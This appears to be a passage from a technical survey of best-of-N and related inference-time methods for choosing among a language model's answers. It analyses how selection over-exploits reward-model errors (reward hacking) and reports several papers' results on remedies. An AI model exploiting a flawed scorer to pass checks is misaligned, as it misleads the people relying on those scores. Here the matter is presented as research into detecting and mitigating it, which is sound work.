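The two theorems are compatible because they measure performance differently, and only the earlier one counts how much better one answer is than another. The worst cases behind the earlier proof contain rare answers of very high true quality. Mishandling them lowers average quality a lot but barely changes win rate, because a win counts the same by any margin. Changing only how the reward model's error is measured would not make best-of-N reliable on average quality, since Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small shortfall in average quality. If answers are simply right or wrong, average quality and win rate amount to the same thing, and both papers find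 a well-tuned best-of-N optimal.

Sriraman and Block argue for the win rate because people usually supply only comparisons. They consider a numerical "true quality" that nobody has observed somewhat artificial. They also note that the squared error depends on the scale of the scores, even though changing that scale doesn't change which answer best-of-N chooses. These are good reasons in ordinary chat, where most answers are acceptable and some are nicer than others. They are weaker where a few answers are dangerous, because the win rate counts a loss by a clumsy answer the same as a loss by one that recommends a lethal dose.

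Huang and colleagues' own experiments favour the milder verdict. They designed a rival method, InferenceTimePessimism, which works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Compute a cut-off from the scores and a caution setting β. A larger β gives a lower cut-off.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score lies above the cut-off. Return the first one accepted.

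Candidates just above the cut-off keep some chance of winning, so no single inflated score decides the outcome.

The researchers compared the pessimistic method with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to generate the answers. With the weakest reward model (1.4 billion parameters), best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than a single answer, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models (3 and 7 billion parameters), best-of-N improved accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the pessimistic method improved it by 12.0% and 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, which ran at its best β while best-of-N ran only at a very large N.

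Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts a larger advantage when quality comes in degrees, but these experiments don't test that.

### Trusting the top score less

Other remedies also make the highest-scoring answer less certain to be chosen. The simplest, from Sriraman and Block, draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of these at random. With M = 16 and N = 1,024, it picks at random from the 64 highest-scoring candidates.

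Best-of-N makes a rare overrated answer up to N times as likely, but this rule never makes it much more than M times as likely, however large N gets. In the earlier example, flawed answers make up 8% of the top sixteenth, so the rule chooses them about 8% of the time, while plain best-of-N with a large N chooses them nearly always. The rule's gain in quality settles at about 1.8 standard deviations, and plain best-of-N never gets above 1.77. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule is close to optimal for win rate and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows, but they report no experiments.

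Soft best-of-N samples one of the candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), instead of always returning the one with the highest score. If three candidates score 2.0, 1.5 and 0 and λ is 2, their chances are 72%, 27% and 1%. At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues choose λ with the HedgeTune algorithm, which needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run every time. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the answers the lottery returns. Beyond that point, sharper selection lowers the quality of the answers.

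They first tested it on an artificial flaw by generating 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversing the relation between score and quality among the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-N. They then trained very small reward models (44 million parameters) on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Soft selection reached the peak quality and avoided the later decline. When a reward model conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

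In the newest test, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator.

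Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over three kinds of error. The rate for a simulator without errors was 49.8%. But results got worse in some cases, such as handing over a soda can, where success fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Each of those two figures comes from only 10 runs, and the researchers picked out the task after seeing the results.

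Unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe became more common as N grew. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, a rule that accepted only movements predicted to be safe still chose an unsafe one in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A safety filter that relies on the same faulty predictions can't remove these movements.

With 75 candidates, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the gain was 1.3 points. These gains come from the better of the four λ values tested, and no single value was best in every condition. Each figure is based on 600 runs, so a four-point gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. The 53.0% is also higher than the rate for hard selection with the error-free simulator,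 so either chance played a part or the simulator's short-range score is an imperfect guide even without added errors.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues keep the maximum but change the score. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty for answers unlike those the generator usually writes. Before use, the developer has the generator answer a set of training prompts and trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. No labels are necessary. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so its prediction error serves as a measure of strangeness. Best-of-N then picks the candidate with the highest value of

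score − λ × prediction error.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, on 500 harder competition problems from MATH, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
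| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty nearly removes the decline and raises the peak by three points, a better result than most remedies achieve when compared with a well-chosen N. The bottom row shows the penalty used alone, which picks the most typical answer and has no information about which answers are correct. Surprisingly, it beat the reward model on all three sets and the combination on two of them.

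The reward model's weakness must be part of the explanation, especially on BigBench-Hard, where almost none of the answers it picked from 512 candidates were correct. Formatting may be another part, since typical answers follow the required format and the answers the reward model scores highest sometimes don't. The result does not show that typical answers are good in general, because if a generator is usually wrong, its typical answers will usually be wrong too.

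The penalty worked less well when Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation. Accuracy at N = 512 was then at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. A larger network that predicted more accurately was slightly worse at detecting strange answers, because it predicted those well too.

### Adding agreement with the other candidates

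Unusual answers also stand out from the rest of the candidates. The method that Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses this directly and picks the candidate with the highest value of

score + β × average similarity to the other candidates.

Suppose candidate A scores 1.0 and has an average similarity of 0.2, while B scores 0.8 and has an average similarity of 0.7. With β = 1, B wins by 1.5 to 1.2. At β = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-N. At a very large β, the reward model's scores have almost no effect, and the method returns the candidate closest to the consensus.

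*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) offers a justification for adding a term that penalizes rare answers. Adding it resembles choosing the answer that does best under the worst plausible error in the reward model's scores. But a rare answer then loses points even when it really is better.

Yu and colleagues object that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of N, since 16 candidates form 120 pairs and 512 form about 131,000. This is a serious problem if a language model has to judge each pair, but much less of one if a program converts each answer into a list of numbers once and then compares the lists.

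Each of these methods adds a setting, such as M, λ or β, and a developer needs some answers of known quality to choose it well. The developer can also use those answers to choose N. The methods are therefore most worth using when the best N varies from prompt to prompt, or when the developer can't tell in advance how reliable the reward model will be.

### When every candidate is bad

If all the candidates are unacceptable, best-of-N still returns one of them. Scores from the usual kind of reward model don't reveal the problem, because they are meaningful only relative to one another. A high score is a sign that an answer is better than the other candidates, but not that it is good enough.

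Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change what the labellers do. Besides choosing between answers, a labeller may reject them all, which economists who study consumer choice call taking the outside option. The model fixes the score of rejection at zero. If the answers have scores R₁, R₂ and so on, the probability that the labeller chooses answer i is

e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) + …),

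where the 1 stands for rejection. With two answers scoring 1.0 and −0.5, the labeller picks the better one 63% of the time, the worse one 14% of the time, and neither 23% of the time. Now zero has a meaning. A labeller who sees a single answer with a positive score is more likely to accept it than to reject it. The threshold can differ between prompts, since people tolerate more in a poem than in a medical answer.

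The winner's curse applies to this threshold too. On a hard prompt, where nearly every answer is unacceptable, each extra candidate is another chance for a bad answer to get a positive score by mistake. Rho and Lee demonstrated this with a tiny generator that was supposed to give negative film reviews positive continuations, using a separate sentiment classifier in place of a human judge. As N increased from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen continuations rose, but the number of unacceptable ones that the reward model accepted grew from 104 to 210.

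Rho and Lee raise the score an answer must reach as N grows. They collect scores from hard prompts and set the threshold so that the best of N answers has the same chance of passing as a single answer had of scoring above zero. If 90% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for N = 16 is the score that 99.3% of them fall below. The system generates 16 candidates and checks the best against the threshold for 16. If it fails, the system generates 16 more and checks the best of all 32 against the higher threshold for 32. If nothing passes, the system can decline to answer or hand the question to a person. Rho and Lee also tried fixing the threshold at zero, which saves time but lets through as many bad answers as before.

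The rising thresholds cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and raised the share of accepted answers that were acceptable from 88.0% to 94.3%. Average quality barely changed (0.466 instead of 0.486). But the system recognised only 65.7% of the acceptable answers, down from 95.4%. A customer service bot that hands over a third of the questions it could have answered may still be worth having if enough people are available to take them.

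The experiment used one narrow task, simulated labellers, and a generator with only 270 million parameters, so its results are weak evidence about larger systems. The missing information is easy to collect, however. Labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset of comparisons, could mark that neither answer was valid, but those cases were removed before training.

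## How can a model choose among its own answers with no examples and no outside scorer?

Self-selection can score a candidate without labels or a second model by using the probabilities the generator gave the candidate's tokens, by comparing the candidate with the others, or by having the generator reread and judge it. None of these methods measures correctness directly, so a high score may mean only that the generator was confident or that the answer resembles what it usually writes.

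An invented example illustrates all the methods. A parent asks, "The label says 5 ml every 6 hours. How much can my child have in a day?" The right answer is 20 ml, in four doses. The generator writes five candidates, three of which mistakenly multiply 5 by 6. The figures illustrate the arithmetic, not how often each method succeeds.

| Candidate | Text | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average log-probability | Self-certainty |
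|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 ml. | 4 | −2.4 | −0.60 | 16.8 |
| B | 20 ml: four doses of 5 ml, six hours apart. | 15 | −6.0 | −0.40 | 17.1 |
| C | 30 ml: six doses of 5 ml. | 10 | −4.5 | −0.45 | 16.9 |
| D | 30 ml a day at most. | 8 | −4.4 | −0.55 | 16.5 |
| E | 30 ml, then several sentences repeating that 5 × 6 = 30 | 50 | −12.5 | −0.25 | 16.1 |

### Choosing by probability

The simplest rule returns the candidate with the highest total log-probability. This favours short answers because every token adds a negative number to the total. The rule picks A, which is correct, but mainly because A has only four tokens.

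Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens gives the average log-probability. Choosing the highest average selects E, which is wrong. A long, repetitive answer has many easily predicted tokens, so one doubtful token has little effect on its average. If the generator gave "30" a probability of 0.6, that token lowers E's total log-probability by 0.51 but its average over 50 tokens by only 0.01. Some authors report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability and ranks candidates identically.

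Both rules look only at the tokens that the generator drew. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the probabilities of all the tokens it could have drawn. At each position they measure the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, to the model's next-token distribution. They then average over the answer:

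self-certainty = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/V) Σⱼ log( (1/V) / pᵢⱼ ),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary item j at position i.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is zero when each token has probability 0.25. It is 0.43 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 for 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The formula counts every token equally, including those with no real chance of appearing, so the score mostly measures how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.32, about three times as much as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, although the leading token is no more likely and has a much stronger rival.

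Because self-certainty is an average, extra tokens don't automatically raise or lower it. Kang and colleagues compared several confidence measures on a set of mathematics problems, and all except self-certainty tended to rise with answer length. Average log-probability also gave high scores to failed attempts that never reached an answer, often because the text had started repeating itself. In the example, self-certainty picks B.

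The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 64 candidates (32 for LiveBench-Math). In CRUXEval-O, the model has to give the output of a short program. The first row shows the accuracy from taking the first candidate that contains a usable answer, which involves almost no selection.

| Selector | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
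|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Average log-probability | 18.3 | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Outcome reward model (3 billion parameters) | – | 89.9 | – | 39.6 |
| Step-by-step verifier for mathematics (7 billion) | – | 95.2 | – | 48.6 |

Self-certainty beat average log-probability on every set, and by more on harder mathematics, but it always lost to majority vote. Its results against the reward models depended on the task. The mathematics verifier was far ahead on school mathematics, its own subject. On code, the verifier still beat self-certainty but lost to majority vote, and the other reward model did worse than taking the first usable answer. An oracle choosing from the same candidates did much better than self-certainty.

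Voting doesn't work for writing programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the Llama model solved 21.9% when using self-certainty to choose among 64 candidates, compared with 18.1% from a single sample. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model specialised in code, solved 55.4% and 52.1%, respectively.

For best-of-N, confidence has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this ability separately from the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, using five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Self-certainty was higher for a right answer than for a wrong answer to the same question 61.5% of the time. Between two questions, average self-certainty was higher for the one the model answered more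 reliably 73.3% of the time. Part of the gap between these figures comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, and without them the gap was no longer clearly different from zero. But 61.5% is not much better than chance, and the figure for GPT-OSS-20B was 52.9%.

Zhou and colleagues found that digits, symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words, and that later pieces of a word get higher certainty than its first piece. A candidate with more formulas can therefore get a higher certainty score without being better.

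Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether probability-based scores depend on the logic of an answer. They drew ten candidates per question, then shuffled the reasoning steps, hid the earlier steps from the model while it scored each later one, or had a tiny model compute the probabilities. Selection accuracy usually changed little, although it fell noticeably in some combinations of model and benchmark. A score that hardly changes when the steps are shuffled can't depend much on whether each step follows from the last.

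Probability scores measure a model's confidence and, to a large extent, the fluency of its answer. A program can compute them for any text, including advice or a refusal, but they don't measure helpfulness or harm. If the model tends to comply with a dangerous request, a fluent, compliant answer will score well.

### Choosing by agreement

Majority vote returns the most common final answer. In the example, 30 ml wins by three votes to two. The usual argument for voting, given in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023), is that we should be more confident in an answer when several different lines of reasoning lead to it.

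Voting strengthens whatever tendency the generator already has. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the generator is right 60% of the time. A vote among 5 candidates is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85%. If the generator is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 15%. A larger N then makes the result worse, even though the right answer is almost certainly among the candidates.

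On questions of fact, majority voting can miss many correct answers among the candidates. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for 32 candidates per question from Qwen3-14B, an open model. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, at least one candidate was right 87.9% of the time, and the majority answer was right 77.1% of the time. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the figures were 24.6% and 7.7%.

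Confidence can break close votes. Kang and colleagues rank the candidates by self-certainty and give the candidate at rank r

(N − r + 1)^p

votes. At p = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and as p grows the top-ranked candidate decides alone. In the example the ranking is B, C, A, D, E. With p = 1 they get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 20 ml wins by 8 to 7. With p = 0.3, which Kang and colleagues suggest for 16 candidates or fewer, 30 ml still wins by 3.7 to 3.0. In their experiments the weighted vote was only slightly better than the plain one, at 64.1% compared with 63.4% on MATH. Choosing the answer whose supporters had the highest average certainty was disastrous, at 32.9%, probably because an answer reached by a single, oddly certain candidate could beat one reached by thirty.

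Weighting can also pick the wrong answer when the scores rank the candidates perfectly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four candidates with the same wrong answer, each scoring 1, and one right candidate scoring 2. The wrong answer wins with a total score of 4 to 2.

Majority vote needs a final answer that a program can extract and match. Chen and colleagues extended it to free text by putting all the candidates into one prompt and asking the model to select the most consistent one. If the answer is a list, for example, the candidates might all differ, but the model can pick the one whose items appear most often in the others.

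With eight candidates from PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for majority vote and 82.9% for a random pick. It also works where votes can't be counted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9% for a random pick to 67.7%. The summaries of government reports it chose also shared more words with expert-written ones than random picks did. More candidates didn't always help. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt held 16, perhaps because models count imperfectly and handle long prompts less well.

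The instruction can ask for something other than consistency. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to pick the most detailed summary, word overlap with the expert summaries rose again, by about two points. The model was then judging how detailed each summary was, rather than how well it agreed with the others.

A candidate's position in the prompt can also decide the choice. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared ReFeri, their method for scoring answers with demonstrations, with a method that shows the model all the candidates together. When GPT-4o-mini chose among five candidates shown together, over 90% of its picks were among the first two. A selector that ignored order would pick one of those two 40% of the time.

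Some of this tendency to pick early candidates is harmless. If three of five candidates agree and the model returns the first of the three, its pick is among the first two 90% of the time, and if four agree, it always is. That could explain why 97% of picks on MATH500, where most candidates are right, were among the first two. It is a poor explanation for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because only about 41% of candidates there were right and agreement should be weaker. On GPQA, 95.5% of picks were among the first two, and accuracy was 42.4%, about one point better than a random pick.

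Chen and colleagues shuffled the candidates and found that accuracy barely changed, but this doesn't rule out an order bias. A model that always picks the first candidate in a shuffled list is picking at random, so its average accuracy would also be stable. PaLM 2-L must have done more than that, because it beat a random pick by seven points. In the example, the first two candidates happen to be correct, so a model with a strong bias toward early candidates would return 20 ml only because of its position. If the order were reversed, it would return 30 ml.

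Agreement measures how similar an answer is to the other candidates, which is a good sign of correctness when correct answers match and wrong ones differ from each other. Questions of helpfulness and harm usually have no final answer to count, so only the free-text version of the method applies to them, and it selects the kind of response the model usually gives. If four of five candidates explain how to do something dangerous and one declines, the method selects an explanation.

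### Asking the generator for a verdict

Researchers at Anthropic tested a more direct approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model proposes an answer, then reads it back in a new prompt that asks whether it is true. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to replying "True". If the raw scores for "True" and "False" before conversion to probabilities are 2.1 and 0.4, then

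P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.1 − 0.4)) = 0.85.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. About 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct. On open-ended questions, the results were also encouraging for P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. P(True) improved when the model saw many of its own samples before judging one of them, which gave it some of the information that voting uses.

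In the example, suppose P(True) is 0.65 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.55 for C, 0.50 for D and 0.80 for E. The selector returns B. E scores nearly as high because its repeated explanation sounds like reasoning.

The model can score each answer from 0 to 10, which works for qualities that come in degrees, but whole-number scores often tie. B and E might both get an 8. A finer score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives B a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, B's average is 8.2. If the probabilities for E are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its average is 8.0.

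In the third variant, the model answers the same yes/no question many times and the system counts the replies. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, accept an answer if the share of "correct" verdicts is at least a threshold τ, reject it if the share is at most 1 − τ, and discard it otherwise. Suppose the model checks each candidate ten times and approves A six times, B nine, C five, D five and E eight. At τ = 0.8 the rule accepts B and E and discards the rest as unclear. At τ = 0.9 it accepts only B. At τ = 1 it accepts nothing, and the system could decline to answer.

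Qi and colleagues used the verdicts to train the model rather than to pick answers for users, so their evidence about selection is indirect. They tested it on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Raising the threshold made the verdicts of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, more accurate. Training on its own verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% for training on true labels. When the training prompts included proofs and open-ended science questions, the gain on a mathematics benchmark was only 1.6 points. They suspect the model couldn't reliably tell plausible but flawed solutions from sound ones, but they couldn't rule out other causes.

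Having a model judge its own answer helps only if the judgment adds information to the log-probabilities the model already produces. Phalod (2026, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*) tested this with five small open models on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science) and TruthfulQA. Each model scored every option by average and by total log-probability, then judged the option with the best average in a separate true/false prompt. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is chance.

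| Model | ARC: average | ARC: total | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

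On school science, the self-check was clearly better than either log-probability for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, the total log-probability beat it for all five, and TinyLlama's check rated wrong answers above right ones most of the time. Rephrasing the check as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B from 0.55 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA.

Phalod suggests, but doesn't claim to have shown, that a model may recognise shaky reasoning but not a fluent falsehood. That fits the results on the two sets, because a model that has learned a misconception will also use it to judge its answer. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the DeepSeek model is about as large as Qwen-7B and did badly on both sets.

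The study is weaker evidence about best-of-N than it looks. The answer options came from the test, not the generator, and the study compared confidence scores across different questions, which Zhou and colleagues found easier than comparing answers to the same question. Total log-probability was also scored on the answers it selected, while the self-check was scored on the answers selected by average log-probability.

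When a model judges its own answer, the verdict is meant to measure correctness, but it reflects the model's confidence on a second reading. This method is useful for alignment because the same procedure works with other questions. "Is this answer true?" can be replaced with "Is this answer harmful?" or "Does this help the person who asked?"

### Judging while the answer is still unfinished

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the model judge partial answers, whereas the methods so far wait until the candidates are complete. When a judgment is bad, the model goes back and tries another continuation. RAIN, short for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a short run of tokens.

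1. From the text fixed so far, sample several continuations and record the probability of each.
2. Choose one to explore. At first this is the most probable one. Later it is the one with the highest value of v + c·p·√T/(1 + n), where v is the average verdict on text that begins this way, p its probability, n how often the search has tried it, T the number of tries for all the alternatives together, and c a constant.
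3. Ask the model whether the text so far is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. Ask again with the labels (A) and (B) swapped, and average the two scores.
4. Update v and n along the branch, and partly for similar alternatives. Add new continuations to the end of the branch, return to the start and repeat.
5. Fix the next piece of text, favouring the continuations that the search visited most, and go on from there.

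In the medicine example, suppose the first piece is "30 ml" with probability 0.6 or "20 ml" with probability 0.4, and c = 1. The search starts with "30 ml". The model replies "(B)" under both orderings, which means "harmful" once and "harmless" once, so the score is 0. Without the swap, a preference for the letter B would have counted as a judgment about harm. The formula then gives "30 ml" 0.30 and "20 ml" 0.40, so the search tries "20 ml". If the model calls that harmless both times, its value becomes 1, and on the next round the formula gives "20 ml" 1.28 and "30 ml" 0.42. All the wrong candidates in the example begin with "30 ml", so choosing "20 ml" early avoids all of them.

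On a dataset of conversations that tests for helpfulness and harmlessness, RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B, an early open model, from 82% to 97% without making them less helpful. GPT-4 graded the answers. On TruthfulQA, RAIN made LLaMA-2-chat 13B, a model already trained on human preferences, 5% more truthful. These gains can't be credited to selection alone, because the search also changes which answers the generator writes. Li and colleagues report that writing whole answers, judging them and starting again was much less efficient than RAIN.

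RAIN relies on the generator's own judgement of harm, so it fails where that judgement fails. It also uses a second, small model to measure how similar two continuations are, but not to judge whether they are good. The method needs no labelled data, but a person still sets the standard. For harm, that standard is a two-sentence instruction and two options, "harmless" and "harmful", and the prompt does not show the model where to draw the line between them.

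## How do examples in the prompt let a model score its own answers?

RAIN's question about harm leaves the model to decide what counts as harmless, but a few good example answers in the prompt (demonstrations) can show it. They change the probability the model gives to every possible answer, so a program can compare a candidate's probability with and without them. If the demonstrations make a candidate much more likely, it is presumably the kind of answer they illustrate.

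Song, Fan and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a selector in *ICDPO*, short for In-Context Direct Preference Optimization, and revised it for a conference as *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO* (2025). The contrastive score of an answer y to a prompt x, given demonstrations d, is

S = log P(y | d, x) − log P(y | x).

### From a training objective to a score

The derivation starts from the usual objective for reinforcement learning on a reward. Training looks for the model π that maximises the average, over its own answers, of

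r(x, y) − β·log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward, π₀ is the original model and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. To check it, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

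r(x, y) = β·log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β·log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the original model can give three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Then Z is 2.79, and the optimal model gives the answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of optimal to original probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each one recovers the rewards.

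Since log Z depends only on the prompt, it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, and the constant β only rescales the scores. Ranking candidates by log(π*/π₀) therefore gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, avoids building a reward model by putting this formula into the Bradley–Terry model and fitting π directly to human comparisons. Song and colleagues use the formula in the opposite direction, computing the reward from the ratio between an optimal model's probabilities and the original model's.

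They also drop the penalty for drift, arguing that demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so its language stays normal. A simpler reason to drop it is that, for the optimal model, the reward minus the penalty equals β·log Z for every answer, so a selector that kept the penalty would score all candidates the same.

Obtaining the optimal model would take the training that ICDPO is meant to avoid, so Song and colleagues assume that the original model with demonstrations in its prompt can replace it. This substitution gives the score S.

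### The procedure

1. Choose demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer. The default is two, drawn at random.
2. Put them before the real prompt and sample the candidates, three by default.
3. For each candidate, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens with the demonstrations in the prompt. The model has already computed these while writing.
4. Run the candidate through the same model without the demonstrations, and add up the log-probabilities again.
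5. Subtract the second total from the first and return the candidate with the largest difference.

Step 4 requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to text in its input. Song and colleagues could not score candidates with GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for tokens the model generated.

The generator does all the scoring, but it gets help from another model's answers. In the main experiments, the generators were base models, which had learned only to continue text, while the example answers came from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. The first version of the paper describes the method as borrowing the alignment of a better model.

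In an invented example, a parent asks whether to give a child another dose of a medicine one hour after the first, because the child still has a fever. The child may take the medicine every six hours. The demonstrations are careful answers to other health questions. The table gives total log-probabilities, and its last two columns are for a variant of the method.

| Candidate | Tokens | No demonstrations | Good demonstrations | Contrastive score S | Bad demonstrations | Good minus bad |
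|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, go ahead." | 5 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| B: "No. Wait until six hours after the first dose." | 11 | −17.0 | −10.0 | 7.0 | −19.0 | 9.0 |
| C: "I'm sorry your child is unwell. It's always wise to be careful with medicine." | 18 | −24.0 | −18.6 | 5.4 | −20.6 | 2.0 |

Plain likelihood picks A, the dangerous answer, whether it is totaled or averaged per token, and with or without the demonstrations. A is the most probable of the three because short, casual answers are common. The contrastive score picks B because the subtraction leaves only the change the demonstrations cause. They make B about 1,100 times as likely as before (e^7) and A about a third as likely.

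### Contrasting good examples with bad ones

The variant in the last column replaces the plain prompt with one that contains bad demonstrations, such as answers that people rejected in a comparison:

Ŝ = log P(y | good demonstrations, x) − log P(y | bad demonstrations, x).

Song and colleagues took the idea from contrastive decoding, which picks each next token by comparing a strong model with a weak one. ICDPO scores whole answers instead, by comparing one model with examples in its prompt to the same model without them.

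Ŝ equals the contrastive score for the good demonstrations minus the contrastive score for the bad ones, so the plain prompt cancels out. The effect of anything the two sets have in common also tends to cancel. In the table, the bad demonstrations happen to be chatty too, so they make C more likely and C's lead over A shrinks. B's score rises because the bad demonstrations make B less likely.

The good and bad prompts differ in their instructions as well as their examples. The good prompt includes an instruction to be as "polite/harmless/helpful/honest" as possible, and the bad one an instruction to be as "offensive/harmful/helpless/misleading" as possible. The score therefore mixes the effects of the examples and the instructions. To measure what the examples contribute, a developer would have to run the two instructions without them.

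### Finding similar demonstrations

The system can retrieve stored examples similar to the current prompt instead of drawing demonstrations at random. Song and colleagues do this in two stages. BM25, a standard search formula, first finds 20 examples that share words with the prompt, giving more weight to rare words. The search uses only the end of each stored conversation, to save time and because the latest text should matter most to a model that writes from left to right. A small network called SBERT then turns each of the 20 into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the system keeps the examples closest to the prompt.

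For a question about lowering the risk of a heart attack, the first stage might rank a question about lowering the risk of gum disease highly, because the two questions share nearly all their words. The second stage would rank one about avoiding heart failure higher.

Similar demonstrations should give the model more information about what a good answer to this prompt looks like, but they can also distort the scores. If a retrieved example is about a medicine that a child may take every four hours, it could raise the probability of a candidate that says "four hours". The contrastive score would then favour a fact copied from the wrong medicine's label.

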